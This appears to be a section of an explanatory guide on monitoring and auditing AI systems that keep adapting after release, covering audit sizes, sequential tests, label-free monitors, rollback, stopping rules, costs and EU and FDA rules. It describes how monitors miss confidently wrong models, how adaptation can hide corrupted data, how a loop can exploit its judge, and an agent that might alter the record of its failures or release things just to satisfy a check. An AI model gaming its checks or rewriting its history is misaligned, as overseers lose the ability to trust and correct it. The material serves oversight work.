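A thorough audit before release reduces the number of cases the operator needs to check later. If the audit establishes the original accuracy almost exactly, about 86 new cases are enough to detect the ten-point fall.

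Average accuracy can hide a complete failure on one kind of task. If 5% of an agent's tasks involve tax and its accuracy on them falls from 90% to zero, overall accuracy falls by only 4.5 points. An audit of 200 cases per period would detect that drop less than a third of the time, and only about ten of the cases would involve tax. The operator would do better to sample each important kind of task separately.

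### Why repeated checks need a different test

The 5% false-alarm rate applies to one comparison. If an operator made 52 independent comparisons in a year, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95^52, or 93%. Dividing the 5% among all 52 comparisons solves this, but each sample then needs about 436 cases instead of 199.

An operator who keeps adding new results to a sample and rerunning an ordinary statistical test after each one will eventually get a false alarm, even if nothing has changed.

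A sequential test allows for repeated looks from the start. One kind uses a *confidence sequence*, which gives a range for the true error rate after every new case. The ranges are wide enough that, with a chosen probability, all of them contain the true rate no matter how long monitoring continues. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) contrasts this with ordinary bounds, which require a fixed sample size in advance, and uses a version that remains valid when the error rate varies over time. The alarm sounds when

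lowest plausible error rate since release > highest plausible error rate before release + tolerance

The tolerance is the extra error that the operator is willing to accept.

This test limits false alarms, but it can be slow. It uses the average error rate since release, so a long good record can mask a recent decline. Suppose the tolerance is 5 points and an agent has a 10% error rate for its first 1,000 tasks and 20% after that. Its average error rate doesn't reach 15% until task 2,000, and the test needs still more data to rule out chance. Starting a new average at regular intervals would speed up detection, but the operator would then have to divide the allowed false alarms among the intervals. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) treats fast detection and control of false alarms as separate goals.

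### What monitoring can guarantee without new labels

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, extended sequential tests to image classifiers that keep adapting to unlabeled pictures. Their monitor needs labels only for a set of 1,000 pictures from before release. It flags a live picture when the model's uncertainty exceeds a threshold, and it bounds the error rate from below:

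error rate now ≥ share flagged now − share flagged but correct before release

For example, suppose the monitor flagged 15% of the original pictures and the model was right about 6% of all pictures despite the flag. If the monitor now flags 30%, the model must be wrong on at least 24%, provided that

share flagged but correct now ≤ share flagged but correct before release + share wrong but not flagged now

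Both "now" shares are averages since release. The monitor also allows for random variation in the samples. Schirmer and colleagues prove that the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen limit, which they set at 20%. The proof assumes that the second inequality holds, that the pictures arrive independently, and that the loss from a single mistake is limited. It assumes nothing about how the pictures change or how the model adapts. The second inequality held in nearly all their experiments, but checking it requires labels for the live pictures, which the operator doesn't have.

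The guarantee doesn't cover missed failures. If a model becomes confidently wrong, the monitor flags fewer pictures and the bound on the error rate falls. The unflagged errors also make the second inequality easier to satisfy. The model can therefore get worse without the monitor raising an alarm, even when every assumption holds.

In practice, the monitor raised an alarm within 25 steps when the pictures became very noisy and raised none when they hadn't changed. Schirmer and colleagues also set a model's learning rate so high that the model collapsed and put every picture in the same category, and the monitor detected this soon afterward.

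The labeled pictures probably made that possible, because the method tests each version of the model on them to choose a new threshold. A collapsed model gets nearly all of them wrong, so the best threshold flags nearly everything. A model that went wrong only on new kinds of pictures would still do well on the labeled ones, and the threshold wouldn't adjust in the same way. The choice of signal also matters. For methods that adapt only a model's final layer, the uncertainty-based alarm failed under severe noise, and Schirmer and colleagues had to use a different measure.

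### When the monitor and the loop share their evidence

*The Premise Is the Problem* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests the use of the same errors to both update and monitor a system, with models that forecast quantities such as electricity use and road traffic. The monitor works like a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets that the latest errors will be unusually large. The alarm goes off if the gambler reaches 20 dollars. If nothing has changed, the bets are fair, and the chance of this ever happening is at most one in 20.

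The bets are fair only if the order of the errors carries no information. But each forecast covered the next 96 time steps, so consecutive forecasts shared 95 of their 96 targets. A single unusual stretch could therefore raise many scores in a row, and the monitor counted each as separate evidence of change. In simulations where nothing had changed, the monitor raised a false alarm in 2 or 3 of 60 runs when every forecast had fresh targets, and in 58 or 59 of 60 when the targets overlapped. Using only every 96th forecast restored the guaranteed limit on false alarms when the scoring method stayed fixed, but when the system was learning, it reduced false alarms without guaranteeing a limit.

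An agent's errors can share a cause. If one client's misleading instruction causes 50 bad contract reviews, an audit that counts them as 50 independent errors will overstate the evidence. Sampling one review per client would be safer.

Adaptation can also hide a change from a monitor that tracks only the system's errors. In Han and colleagues' experiments, the adapting system adjusted to a lasting change within 96 steps and its errors returned to normal, while a frozen copy's errors stayed high. This may mean the system has adapted well, but if the change came from corrupted data, the system has learned the corruption and its errors no longer reveal it.

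Running a frozen copy alongside the loop preserves the warning and shows whether adapting is worthwhile. When Han and colleagues delayed the feedback as it would be in real use, the adapting system did worse than the frozen one in 29 of 30 comparisons. The system was a particular kind of statistical filter, so this doesn't mean that adaptation usually fails, but it does show why an operator should make the comparison.

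An automatic response to an alarm can do damage. In one design, each alarm made the system more responsive to new data for the next 50 steps. This helps after a real change but makes the system follow noise after a false alarm. Han and colleagues found that some responses acted too often on clean data and others failed when the data corruption continued. Pausing updates while someone investigates seems a safer default if the current version is good enough to keep running.

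### Limiting and reversing updates

PROCTOR allows at most two changes to instructions and one new example per edit, unless the diagnosing model finds that two rules contradict each other. A cap like this makes each edit easier to inspect and slows the buildup of narrow rules. Small edits still add up, so the operator also needs a limit on drift from the released version and should require a new audit when the loop reaches that limit.

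To reverse an update, the operator needs a saved copy of everything that affects behavior, including the weights, the instructions, the memory, the judge and the program that turns the judge's answer into a score. If the judge has changed since the last good version, restoring only the agent may cause the same drift again.

Wahi's system returns to the last good prompt after a failed edit, and Park and Choi's returns to the last accepted website. This works when the failure appears immediately. But if quality has declined slowly, the last accepted version is already worse than the original, so an operator should also keep the version that passed the original tests and check that it still works with current tools and data.

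Frequent updates make the source of a problem harder to find. A company that released a version every five hours and audited once a week would go through about 33 versions between audits. If one of them caused a sudden decline, repeatedly testing the middle version and halving the range would identify it in five or six steps. But each step might need a couple of hundred more labeled outputs, and a gradual decline would have no single cause.

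Rollback also leaves some effects in place. It cannot recall an email the agent has sent or undo a payment. Unwanted habits can also persist in training data, as happened after OpenAI removed the reward that had encouraged its models to mention goblins. An operator should therefore record which version produced each output, note or skill, and remove the suspect ones from memory and future training.

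Park and Choi recommend keeping records in a log that can't be overwritten, so that an agent can't change the history of its failures. In their design, a rejected cycle also leaves a file that the next cycle must read first. They based these recommendations on experience with one deployment and did not test them separately.

### When to stop adapting

A loop should stop when its updates no longer bring measurable gains in true quality. The proxy score can't show when that point has come, but these signs can help:

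- The adapting version does no better than the frozen copy on recent labeled cases.
- Training results keep improving while held-out results stay flat or fall.
- The supply of ground truth has dried up, or audits can't keep pace with the updates.
- Nearly all rollouts agree, so that training on votes has little left to learn from.

The last sign means that further training is pointless, but the answers may still be wrong. If the loop has settled on errors, the operator needs to stop training and restore an earlier version.

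For agents with open-ended goals, Park and Choi propose a limit on stagnation. Their evaluator counts how many days the real-world measures have been flat. After a set number of days, it stops counting analysis as progress. It then accepts a cycle only if the agent releases something meant to attract users, improves the product in a way that outsiders confirm, or refers the decision to a person. This rule would have ended the run of 57 accepted cycles in their field case much sooner. The rule could also push an agent to release something just to satisfy it, so the effects of those releases would need measuring too.

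### What the checks cost

Wahi recorded the token use and duration of one round on a suite of 100 contracts. The models that diagnosed the failures, drafted the edit and graded it used about 15,000 tokens, while running the test cases used about 45 million. Measuring the edit's effect therefore took about 3,000 times as many tokens as producing and grading it. The round lasted 14 minutes, and none of the safeguards rejected anything.

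| Check | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate, agreement, entropy and length | Almost nothing, if the loop already keeps records | Confident, stable errors |
| Drift from the released version | Scoring a sample of answers with the old model | Whether the change is good |
| Mechanical checks on edits | Almost nothing | Anything without a rule |
| Grading model | Thousands of tokens per edit | Effects that appear only in use |
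| Rerunning test cases | Tens of millions of tokens for Wahi's 100 contracts | New tasks, and errors shared with the test's judge |
| Expert audit | About 50 hours for 199 cases at 15 minutes each | Small falls and rare tasks |
| Measured outcomes | Access to the records and time for results to arrive | Anything the measure leaves out |

It makes sense to run the quick checks on every update and stop as soon as one fails, as Wahi does. But an operator shouldn't cut the more demanding audits merely because the quick checks keep passing, since a majority that is confident but wrong will pass all of them. The audit schedule has to depend on how much harm an undetected error could do.

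### What the law requires

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, covers high-risk systems that keep learning after release. It requires their developers to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and to take measures against any such feedback loops. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyze performance data throughout a system's lifetime. Under Article 43, changes that a provider planned and documented at the first official assessment don't require a new one, so providers have a reason to decide in advance what a loop may change.

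Most of these duties are not yet in force. The National Law Review reports that an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on July 27, 2026 and postponed many of the deadlines. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) gives new dates of December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for those built into regulated products. The delay gives the EU's standards committee time to explain how providers can comply. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, updated in October 2026, the law is also expected to take full effect in 2028.

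The high-risk category includes uses such as hiring, education, credit and law enforcement. It would normally cover a loop that kept retraining a system for screening job applicants, but not an ordinary coding assistant. The provision on feedback loops also applies only to systems that continue to learn after release, so it excludes a system that uses best-of-n with fixed weights, even though such a system can exploit its judge just as effectively.

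The US Food and Drug Administration takes a similar approach to planned changes in medical devices that use AI. Its December 2024 guidance describes a "predetermined change control plan", in which a manufacturer lists the changes it intends to make, explains how it will test them and assesses their risks. Once the agency has authorized the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one. Such a plan could cover a model that retrains on new scans within fixed limits, but it would be much harder to write one for an agent that rewrites its own instructions, because the manufacturer would have to say in advance what kinds of instructions the agent might write.
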